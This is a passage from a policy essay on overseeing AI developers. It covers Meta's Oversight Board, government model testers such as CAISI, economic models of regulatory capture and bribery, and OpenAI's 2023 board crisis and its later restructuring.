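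The Board also depends on Meta for information. Its largest inquiry concerned cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them, which left some harmful posts up for days. The Board investigated only after a whistleblower inside Meta had revealed the programme. It then obtained information that no outsider had seen and made 32 recommendations, and Meta greatly shortened the delays.

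Meta's Oversight Board can rule on individual posts but has no vote on the company's rules, and Meta can leave it out of a decision altogether. In May 2022, Meta withdrew a request for the Board's guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checkers and relaxed the rules on hate speech, which Hetzner's *Meta’s oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg’s decision* (2025) reports took the Board by surprise.

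The Board's other weakness is its funding. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. It put in $130 million at the start and in 2022 promised another $150 million over three years. Accounts of the 2024 contribution differ. The Board reported $30 million, whereas Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cites a Reuters figure of at least $30 million a year for three years.

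Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that by April 2026 Meta had cut the Board's funding and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. In May it agreed to a further payment to keep the Board running through 2028, which MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts at $13 million. Platformer's sources blamed shifting priorities and the cost of AI infrastructure, so the cuts are not good evidence of retaliation. They do show the limits of an irrevocable trust, which prevents Meta from taking money back to punish the Board but not from declining to renew its funding.

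No other platform has joined the Oversight Board or set up an equivalent. Companies that considered doing so told Klonick that their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino adds that rivals didn't want to give Meta the credit, and that they could read the Board's published opinions for free. In October 2026 the Board made its case to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. Yoshino doubts that the developers will create anything similar until AI causes a crisis of comparable size.

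### Government testers that need permission

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have an advantage over company boards because a developer cannot abolish them. But neither is a regulator. The British government created its institute in 2023 without a statute, so staff can ask a developer for early access to a model, information about its safeguards or a fix, but they cannot demand them. CAISI has also tested models under voluntary agreements, and a June 2026 executive order kept pre-release testing voluntary in the United States.

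A developer that can refuse access can also limit it, for instance by giving testers a few days when they need weeks. The policy writer Leicht points out that outside evaluators also need a developer's invitation to find out what happened after an accident, and that the public rarely receives a full account.

The US government changed CAISI's task as easily as the British government had changed its own institute's. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI, made it the industry's main government contact for testing, and told it to concentrate on national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

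Lutnick also asked CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Staff who find a serious fault in an American model might therefore be supplying evidence to the foreign regulators they are supposed to resist. CAISI now has two aims that can conflict, though this doesn't prove that it has softened any finding.

Staffing may limit CAISI more than its mandate does. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) observes that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise but lacks the latest testing methods, the developers' talent and its own access to models. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. Special hiring rules could let the government recruit them faster, but it would still pay them less than the companies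 do. Khan therefore considers a revolving door between government and developers almost unavoidable and recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

### A mandatory test that cannot stop a release

Compulsory testing might remove the need for a developer's permission to test a model, but it can still leave the developer to decide whether to release it. OpenAI proposed this arrangement in June 2026, in a blueprint for federal law that Khan examines. Once the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response.

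CAISI could not block a release under this plan. It would also have to meet a deadline set by law. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline were 60 days, each evaluation took a team 45 days, and CAISI had two teams. If five developers submitted models in the same week, CAISI could finish only two evaluations before the deadline, and the other three models could go on sale untested. This could happen without coordination, since companies often release models in response to one another. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly, unless the days CAISI spent waiting for answers didn't count toward the 60.

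Khan concludes that the busier CAISI was, the less the rule would bind. A draft House bill implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, but she expects the main constraints to be shortages of specialist staff and classified computing facilities, which take time to obtain even with money. She suggests matching the funding to the workload or granting a time-limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, either of which would make the test more than a formality.

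| Body | What a company must do | What the body can only request |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Obey rulings on individual posts and answer recommendations | Information and changes to rules or systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Access, information, fixes or a delay |
| CAISI under voluntary agreements | Nothing beyond what the company has agreed | Wider access, fixes or a delay |
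| CAISI under OpenAI's blueprint | Submit its most capable models and publish the findings and its response | Fixes or a delay |

Khan accepts that OpenAI's design avoids placing a single government censor between a company and the public, which matters if a minister might misuse the power. The developer would also face bad publicity if it ignored a warning, and could be liable for severe harm. She finds this workable for most risks but weak for catastrophic ones, because compensation cannot undo an engineered epidemic. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

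Even an evaluation finished on time would be worth little if the tests were poor. The blueprint uses "severe risk" in several provisions without defining it, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. CAISI would write the methods with developers and use measurements they supplied. Developers would also decide what to remove from their public reports as trade secrets or security risks. Khan proposes that a regulator receive an uncensored copy and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about what to remove.

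### False reassurance

People who rely on a weak oversight body can be worse off than if it didn't exist. A legislature might postpone a law because an institute is already testing models, and a hospital might buy a system because the government has evaluated it, without knowing that the testers had only a week and limited access. Khan warns of a similar effect inside government. If an official institute applied standards that the industry had written, its authority would lend credibility to the industry's preferences. She would prefer a more modest body without that authority.

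OpenAI's blueprint could leave the country with less AI oversight than it has now while a national framework is being built. It would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety and rely on a federal system instead. California's law is already in force, but many of the federal tests and most of the auditors do not exist yet. Congress could remove the state rules at once but would need years to build the replacement.

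Outsiders would have trouble noticing that an oversight body has too little power. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the public has no independent way to tell a frontier developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, and contrasts this with aviation, where Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example, because the official approval that reassured 737 MAX passengers relied heavily on the company's self-certification.

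Did Meta's Oversight Board reassure people falsely? Before he joined, Yoshino worried that it might serve as a "heat shield" for the company. He now says he has seen no evidence of this, and notes that the Board did not slow the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. As a member, he has an interest in the answer, and one law in one jurisdiction is a limited test. Still, critics who claim that private oversight prevents regulation should be able to name a law it prevented, and the Board is where they would most expect to find one.

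### Influence without the power to block

Oversight bodies that cannot stop a company have still changed what companies do. In its first report, in 2019, Axon's AI ethics board advised against face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. The nine members who resigned in 2022 listed this kind of influence among their reasons for having stayed (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022).

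Meta's Oversight Board has had similar successes. It persuaded the company to label AI-generated images and video, and to accept that "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan used in Iranian protests, meant "down with Khamenei" in that context and was not a threat to kill the country's supreme leader. Posts containing the slogan on the same Instagram accounts rose by 29% after Meta changed its policy.

Trust helped the Board. Klonick says that senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill it came to value it, partly because its members did difficult thinking that the policy team would otherwise have had to do. They might have been less forthcoming with a body that had blocking power, since anything they told it could have become grounds for an order. This is a real drawback of coercive power, and voluntary testing institutes have good reason to mention it when they explain why developers share models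 early.

Government testers have had smaller but more relevant effects. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also credited the UK institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to changes.

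These cases differ in how much the company had to give up. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to repair a flaw that exposed its customers, and could do so without withdrawing the product. Axon gave up a face-recognition feature it had not yet sold and a drone it had not yet built. Meta could change its policy on a slogan without losing much revenue. None of these cases involved a developer holding back a finished frontier model because of an outside body's published finding while racing its competitors.

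Late advice is also much less useful for the release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, than for a content rule. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post, although an election may have passed by then, but a developer that releases weights cannot recall the copies.

### The minimum an oversight body needs

Yoshino and Lemos propose giving an AI company's oversight body irrevocable funding and its members fixed, staggered terms. The company could remove members only for cause. The body would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its advice. These rules would have protected Google's council from its sudden end and made Axon explain itself before announcing its drone. But Meta's Board has most of these protections and still faces a shrinking budget and missing data.

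An oversight body therefore also needs a right to information that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. A model tester needs enough access and time to check the developer's main safety claims, and its deadline should pause while the developer withholds an answer. The body must be able to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval, with narrow exceptions for details that would help an attacker. Someone other than the company being judged should renew the body's funding well before the money runs out, and increase it as the number of models to test grows.

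These powers may be enough for harms that a company can correct afterwards. A developer that must publish a credible warning next to its reply could lose customers by ignoring it, at least if they care about the warning. For harms that nobody can reverse, the body also needs a way to delay a model's release until the test is complete, because otherwise a developer that expects a bad result can wait for the deadline to pass. A short, time-limited extension, available only for the most dangerous capabilities, would do this without giving the testers a permanent veto.

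## Why does giving a body more power make it more worth capturing?

Even a body that does its job well becomes more worth capturing as it gains power. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled what happens when officials control decisions that other people would pay to influence. Their examples are police officers, railways and polluters, but the reasoning applies equally to officials who decide whether a company may release an AI model.

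### How good work can lead to capture

A law gives powers to an office, and whoever holds the office next receives them without breaking any rule. For example, an AI licensing board might spend five years earning the trust of courts and developers. If a new government then appoints a majority of its own as members' terms end, the new members inherit both the board's legal powers and people's habit of obeying it, which is stronger because their predecessors did well.

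Woodrow Wilson complained in 1913 that private interests controlled American courts through the nomination of judges. "Selection is of more radical consequence than election," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001). Industrialists influenced the party machines that picked judges, so they had an advantage before any case began. Albert Cardozo, a judge whom the New York party boss William Tweed had put on the bench, used the court's ordinary powers to pardon or dismiss several hundred known criminals who were, or might become, useful to Tweed's circle.

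Someone who controls the information an oversight body acts on can also make the body serve them, even if it follows a sound procedure. Suppose a law requires the body to suspend any model that two accredited laboratories say could help design a pathogen. A competitor with influence over two of these laboratories could get a safe model suspended even though the body's members applied the rule correctly. A false report to an advisory panel might lead to an embarrassing statement, but the same report to a body with blocking power would stop the product's sales.

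The tools and precedents a body creates can also outlast its original purpose. Tests that identify models capable of serious cyberattacks would also show an intelligence service which models to acquire. An emergency order that everyone accepted on thin evidence because the danger was real could later serve as a precedent for an order against a company the government disliked.

Legislatures often add powers to a body that already works. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and in 1906 it let the commission set railway rates. Richard Olney advised a railroad president to make use of the commission in 1892, before it had that power. Any railroad that had gained influence over the commission by 1906 would have gained a say over prices as well.

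Precedents also give companies a reason to resist. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that a steel mill or railroad that concedes liability for one accident invites claims for every similar accident, so it may spend far more on a case than the case is worth. The first developer to face a blocking order would have the same reason to fight it, even if the blocked model mattered little.

### The price of an honest official

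Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how to pay police officers, auditors and other enforcers so that they refuse bribes. The model, which Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out in a few lines, assumes that officials care only about money and that dismissal is the only punishment. An official earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. If she takes a bribe b, her superiors detect it with probability p, and she has to take the other job. Otherwise she keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty pays at least as well as corruption if

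w − v ≥ b × (1 − p) / p.

The left side is the extra pay that makes her job worth keeping, and it has to grow in proportion to the bribe. If superiors detect one bribe in five, the extra pay must be four times the bribe. An official who might receive €100,000 for a favourable report would need €400,000 more than she could earn elsewhere. If a new law let her block a model, and a developer would pay €5 million for her approval, she would need an extra €20 million. Even if superiors detected 80% of bribes, she would need an extra €1.25 million. Good pay can protect an official against small bribes, but a legislature can increase the value of her decisions faster than any government could raise her salary.

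Becker and Stigler suggested that the state could recover the extra pay by charging each official an entrance fee of the same amount. Overall, she would earn only the market wage but would still have a lot to lose, so the state could save money by checking rarely. But Olken notes that a state that collects large fees gains by dismissing people without cause. This would be a serious flaw for an AI oversight body, because a hostile government could disable the body by dismissing its officials and profit from doing so.

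Corruption can also spread among colleagues if those who take bribes don't report one another. In Olken's simplest version, the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. If the extra pay equals the bribe, corruption becomes worthwhile once more than half of an official's colleagues are corrupt. If the bribe doubles and pay stays the same, the threshold falls to a third. A more powerful body attracts larger bribes, so fewer corrupt members could be enough to make corruption worthwhile for the rest.

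Field evidence supports parts of this model. In an experiment in Indonesian villages that were building roads, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and too weak to support a criminal charge. Village officials also gave more of the paid work to relatives, which the auditors did not check. Officials are deterred by the chance of punishment, which can stay low even when an inspection is certain.

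Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospitals in Buenos Aires, which Olken also presents, found that the effects of pay and monitoring depend on each other. After a crackdown on corruption began in 1996, the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by 14.6%. When monitoring eased the following year, prices rose again but stayed 9.7% below their original level. Higher pay for purchasing officers made a clear difference to prices only in this second stage, compared with the months before the crackdown. When the researchers ignored the changes in monitoring, they found no significant effect of pay.

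### Lowering the stakes

If a government can't pay officials enough to refuse a large bribe, it can try to make their decisions worth less to the people who would bribe them. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in a journal in 1991) has this as its main result. In its model, Congress buys the output of a monopoly that knows whether its own costs are low or high, and an agency sometimes finds out which and obtains proof. The agency can hide the proof but cannot fabricate any, so a bribe can only get it to keep quiet about what it found.

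A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference as extra profit, and it will spend up to that amount to keep the agency quiet. Favours such as future jobs usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. Suppose the extra profit is $100 million and the firm must spend $1.25 to give officials a benefit they value at $1. Silence is then worth at most $80 million to the agency, and Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency $80 million of taxpayers' money for proof that the firm's costs are low.

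Congress can reduce the $100 million, and so save money, by offering high-cost firms terms closer to a refund of their costs, which leaves a low-cost firm less to gain by posing as one. But a firm whose costs Congress refunds has little reason to cut them. Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should accept some of this inefficiency. They add that as outside groups become better organised, Congress should give the agency less freedom over prices, pollution levels and other matters those groups care about.

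A developer may want a testing institute to hide its finding that a model is dangerous. If reporting the finding would lead to a permanent ban, the institute's silence is worth all of the model's future revenue to the developer. If the report would first lead to a short delay and a repair, silence is worth only a few weeks of sales. A legislature that chooses the milder consequence gives developers less reason to corrupt the institute, but it also accepts a weaker response to a model that should be banned permanently.

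Laffont and Tirole describe visible collusion as the tip of an iceberg. The larger, hidden part is the rules that exist only because collusion is possible, and the inefficiency those rules cause. An oversight body with no record of bribery may still be much less useful than it would be if nobody had reason to bribe it.

Laffont and Tirole's model also suggests that pressure from opposite sides may not keep a body balanced. An environmental group that wants the monopoly to produce less, and so pollute less, may benefit when Congress doesn't know the firm's true costs, and the monopoly benefits too. Laffont and Tirole call the two "objective accomplices" because their pressures add up instead of canceling out. The same could happen in AI if a developer wanted to hide a security flaw and an intelligence service wanted to exploit it, since both would prefer the testing institute to say nothing.

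Two assumptions limit where the result applies. The first is that Congress wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. They suggest that if nobody in the system is benevolent, limiting the authority of the whole regulatory structure may be better. The second is that the agency cannot invent evidence, so the model does not cover cases where officials block a safe product on a false charge.

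*The Choice Between Market Failures and Corruption* (Acemoglu and Verdier, 2000) models corruption in which inspectors can make false charges. Firms choose between a clean technology, which costs them something and benefits everyone, and a dirty one, which costs them nothing. The government cannot see which they have chosen, so it sends inspectors, fines dirty firms and subsidises clean ones. An inspector can accept a bribe to report a dirty firm as clean, or threaten to report a clean firm as dirty unless it pays him. In both cases the amount at stake for the firm is the fine plus the subsidy, so a policy strong enough to change what firms do also gives them a reason to pay inspectors.

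Søreide and Rose-Ackerman (2017) observe that an official can demand a larger share of the gains when he has more power or when the decision matters more to the client. In the extreme case, he can threaten unlawful harm and collect money for leaving the client alone.

Acemoglu and Verdier find that hiring more inspectors reduces the temptation to take bribes. Suppose the clean technology costs a firm 10. If inspectors visit one firm in ten, the fine and subsidy must add up to 100 before firms will choose it. If they visit every second firm, 20 is enough. An inspector who can extract half the amount at stake could demand a bribe of 50 in the first case but only 10 in the second, so he also needs less pay to stay honest. The best size for the bureaucracy is therefore larger when officials are corruptible than when they are honest. In the model, a government trying to limit corruption at the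 lowest cost also ends up with a growing, well-paid agency, so growth and high pay alone don't prove critics' suspicions that an agency is enriching itself.

Tolerating some corruption can make sense. If a fifth of the inspectors take bribes, their visits no longer give firms a reason to be clean, so the fine and subsidy must rise from 20 to 25 to compensate, which makes the remaining bribes larger. But if few inspectors are dishonest and the pollution is serious, paying every inspector enough to stop the least honest ones may cost more than it saves. If the pollution is minor, the government does better to leave the firms alone.

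Part of this reasoning suits frontier AI well. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a well-staffed body could examine every major release and rely on moderate penalties. The argument for tolerating corruption is much less convincing for AI, because a single missed model could cause most of the harm the body exists to prevent, whereas a missed polluter adds only a little to total pollution.

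### When a larger penalty stops working

Legislators who want to deter a very rich company are likely to raise the maximum fine. Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) explain why this can fail. In their model, a firm can invest in the ability to hurt the official who enforces the law against it, for example by hiring lawyers to delay proceedings, complaining to her superiors, attacking her character or donating to her political opponents. The official gets some benefit from enforcing the law, such as a better career or a clear conscience, but she gives up once the firm can hurt her at least as much as she benefits. If gaining that ability costs the firm less than the fine, the firm pays for it and escapes the fine.

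They use this to compare three kinds of law. Regulation fines a firm that neglects a required precaution, whether or not anyone is hurt. Negligence law makes a careless firm pay after an accident. Strict liability makes it pay after any accident, careless or not. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and cuts the risk of an accident from 10% to 5%, and an inspector would notice its absence half the time. The smallest penalties that would persuade the firm to take the precaution are then:

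- 20 under regulation, because the firm faces a 50% chance of paying
- 100 under negligence law, because it pays only if the 10% risk comes true
- 200 under strict liability, because the precaution removes only half of that risk.

If X is 60, only regulation can work, because the firm would rather pay 60 than risk either of the larger penalties. If X is 15, none of the three works, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that having no rule would be better, because the firm would waste resources defeating one.

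"The Rise of the Regulatory State" argues that the United States moved from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917 because companies had more to gain from influencing judges. Companies had grown so large that they faced enormous claims, while the cost of influencing a judge had not grown in proportion. In 1888, a modest Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. Large companies also gained an advantage over small ones, because the cost of defeating the law was a smaller part of their business.

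*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that regulators can also be biased or subverted, so neither courts nor agencies are always better. Regulation did well in Glaeser and Shleifer's comparison because its penalties were small and likely to be imposed. A regulator that can fine an AI developer 3% of its global turnover, or keep its main product off the market, lacks that advantage, so the objection matters for AI.

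### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer would gain 50 by releasing an unsafe model. An oversight body detects half of all unsafe releases and imposes a penalty F. The developer can also neutralise the body in advance, by any of the methods above, at a cost of X.

The developer behaves only if neither form of misconduct is profitable. The expected penalty for an unsafe release is 0.5F, which must be at least 50, so F must be at least 100. Neutralising the body must also cost at least as much as the developer would gain, so X must be at least 50.

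Suppose an outsider, perhaps a politician or a competitor, wants to control the body. Control is worth 0.5F to him, because he can threaten companies with the penalty F and collect half of it in money or favours. He has to spend X to take control, so he stays away as long as F is no more than twice X.

| Cost of taking the body (X) | Penalties that deter the developer | Penalties that keep the outsider away | Penalties that do both |
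|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | Up to 80 | None |
| 50 | 100 or more | Up to 100 | Exactly 100 |
| 60 | 100 or more | Up to 120 | 100 to 120 |
| 100 | 100 or more | Up to 200 | 100 to 200 |

If the outsider must spend 60 to capture the body, a penalty of 110 deters the developer without making capture worthwhile. Suppose the legislature raises the penalty to 200 in response to a serious accident. The developer still follows the rules, but the outsider can now spend 60 to gain something worth 100. The legislature has made the body worth capturing, even though no company has broken the rules since the change.

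If X, the cost of capturing the body, is 40, no penalty will deter the developer, who would spend 40 to gain 50 even if the penalty were 1,000. A larger penalty only makes the body more attractive to the outsider. Raising X from 40 to 60 would solve both problems, so making a body harder to capture can matter more than increasing its penalties.

Better detection helps in some cases. If the body detected 80% of unsafe releases, a penalty of 62.5 would be enough to deter the developer. With X at 60, the workable range would then widen to between 62.5 and 120. With X at 40, better detection would make no difference, because the developer would still neutralise the body first.

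Another approach is to limit what an outsider can do with the body once he controls it. If the body had to publish convincing evidence before penalising anyone, control might be worth only 0.2F to him. With X at 60, the highest safe penalty would rise from 120 to 300. A legislature could also raise X by protecting officials from removal and giving them legal aid, or by dividing power among several bodies so that an outsider has to capture more than one.

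### Bribes combined with threats

The models of bribery described so far assume that an official who refuses an offer is no worse off. Colombian judges who dealt with drug cases often could not refuse safely. In their first week in office, many received the message "plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds threats to a model of bribery. These include violence, but also lawsuits and smear campaigns, which an official overseeing AI would be more likely to face.

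Suppose an official would accept no less than 100 for a corrupt favour, because of the risk and guilt. A group that can offer only money won't bribe her unless the favour is worth at least 100 to it. If the group can also threaten her with harm equivalent to losing 60, a bribe of 40 is enough. It has to carry out the threat only if she refuses. If doing so costs it 30, and one official in ten refuses regardless, the group breaks even on a favour worth about 43. Threats therefore make corruption worthwhile for many groups that would not gain from using bribes alone. Because threats also make each bribe smaller, the modest sums that lobbyists spend on officials are weak evidence that their influence is modest.

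A few punishments can make many threats credible. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC began using threats to demand that 463 mayors resign. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 had resigned.

In this example the official ends up 60 worse off whether she accepts or refuses, so people with good careers elsewhere stop applying. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that giving officials control over more resources can lower the quality of the people who hold office, because more groups become willing to pressure them. They acknowledge that it could also have the opposite effect, since able people may like a job that gives them freedom to use their skills. Their model leaves that out, so it identifies a danger without showing how large it is.

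Threats also complicate the case for higher pay. Pulejo and Querubín, in *Plata y Plomo*, found that raising the pay of Italian municipal politicians significantly increased criminal attacks on them. Their explanation is that better-paid politicians are less willing to serve criminal interests. If so, higher pay made officials harder to bribe, as Becker and Stigler's model predicts, and criminals turned to violence instead. An oversight body that pays its members well also needs to protect them.

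Immunity from lawsuits is one form of protection. In 2002, during Argentina's economic collapse, banks could easily sue the officials who regulated them. The president of the central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity for its leadership, partly because he had trouble attracting distinguished people to two vacant board seats. He resigned after Congress refused. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces corruption where powerful groups can manipulate weak courts. Where courts work well, it may do more to protect dishonest officials. An AI oversight body could instead pay to defend its members against lawsuits over their official work, while leaving them open to prosecution for taking bribes.

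### Does strength protect a body?

Giving a body less power does not always make it safer from capture. In 1887 Henry Adams wrote that a weak government in a commercial society "will quickly become a corrupt government", which encourages companies to seek control of it. A weak body may have only a few poorly paid staff and no reporters following its work. A strong one can recruit people who want their decisions to matter, and judges, journalists and companies have more reason to watch it, so it may be harder to capture.

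The worked example left this effect out because it kept X fixed as the penalty rose. Suppose X is always 10 less than 0.6F. With a penalty of 50, the outsider can spend 20 to capture the body and gain something worth 25. With a penalty of 150, he would have to spend 80 to gain 75, so he leaves the stronger body alone, and the developer is deterred too.

The result reverses if X, the cost of capture, grows more slowly. Suppose it starts at 30 and rises by only 0.2 for each unit of penalty. The outsider then leaves a body with a penalty of 50 alone but captures one with a penalty of 150, because capturing it costs him 60 and is worth 75 to him. More power is dangerous when the gains from controlling a body grow faster than the cost of capturing it, and whether they do can differ from one body to another.

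There is little direct evidence on which case is more common. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, say it is an open secret among researchers that the evidence on capture is weak. The World Bank research on bank supervisors found that independence could backfire when supervisors were too powerful, which fits the second case but doesn't establish it.

Competition between powerful interests may raise the price of capture without preventing it. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought for control of the Erie railroad, the New York legislature in effect auctioned its decisions to them. Gould won by paying larger bribes to more legislators. Two equally rich AI developers might likewise make a regulator's favour more expensive, but one of them could still buy it.

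How hard it is to take over a body also depends on who is trying. A company that wants to influence a respected regulator may have to win over many experienced people who could expose it. A president who can dismiss the regulator's members needs only to sign an order, however good its staff are. Expertise and public scrutiny therefore probably protect better against industry capture than against political capture, where the rules on appointment and dismissal matter more.

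New bodies are in more danger of capture because a legislature can grant them blocking power in a single vote, while they need years to recruit experts and earn a reputation that deters interference. An AI regulator that received all its powers at once would be very valuable to an outsider when it was easiest to take over. Legislators could reduce that risk by first securing the body's funding and protecting its officials from removal, and by withholding the strongest powers until it has the staff to use them.

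## Have boards and trusts been able to check AI companies?

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, which no testing institute or advisory ethics board can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave this power, directly or indirectly, to people who were supposed to put a public mission above profit. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within five days. Anthropic's trust has now chosen most of the company's directors but has not faced a similar public fight.

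### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, so investors got no vote on who ran the company, and they also accepted a cap on their returns. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and still had no seat on that board.

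The directors owed their duty to the mission, and a majority of the six could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of them dismissed Sam Altman. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

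Investors pressed the board to change its mind. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

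No court overturned the dismissal, and the directors could lawfully have stood by it, but the company would have had hardly any staff. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so the employees could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. A board can replace one executive, or perhaps a tenth of the workforce, but not nine in ten of its researchers and engineers while competitors are hiring.

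The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But they had other motives for signing, since many admired Altman and the board had given them no reason to accept his removal. A better-prepared board might have kept some employees' support by explaining its decision and lining up a credible successor, but nobody can know whether that would have been enough.

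The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the common account of the episode as a defeat of safety by profit goes beyond the evidence. After the dismissal, the people whom the board governed forced out most of its members, which comes close to subversion. But they did so openly and by threatening to resign, which they had every right to do.

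### What the attorneys general obtained

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's removal and return. Under the company's first plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. Two state attorneys general were obstacles to the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, was legally responsible for representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervised the charitable assets OpenAI held there.

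Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and Bonta intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two officials negotiated conditions for several more months and in October 2025 agreed not to oppose the revised plan. They had this influence because OpenAI needed their consent, or at least needed them not to sue, and they had less of it once the restructuring was complete.

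OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

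The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's conditions in a contract. Neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court can enforce it. Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. During that period, the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

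But an attorney general who disliked a proposed change could not veto it during the notice period and would have to persuade a court to stop it. The memorandum also leaves the decision to give up the controlling shares with the Foundation's board. The requirement that a majority of the company's directors be independent is similarly limited, because the company's own board decides who qualifies.

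The memorandum also reflects California's economic interest in OpenAI. It praises the company for bringing the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, commits it to keeping its headquarters there, and requires notice of any plan to move them. An official who wants a company to stay has a reason to go easy on it. Bonta sued OpenAI a year later, which suggests that he did not go easy on the company, at least after a serious incident.

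### One board or two?

Bonta defended the agreement in a statement to Fortune (2025), saying he had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to put safety first. The coalition Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed the agreement's rule that directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety, and called it a critical foundation for the rest.

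Other critics thought the nonprofit would never use its power. One of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business. The events of 2023 don't fully support either side of this argument, because the nonprofit's board did use its power to try to impose a decision, but the attempt failed.

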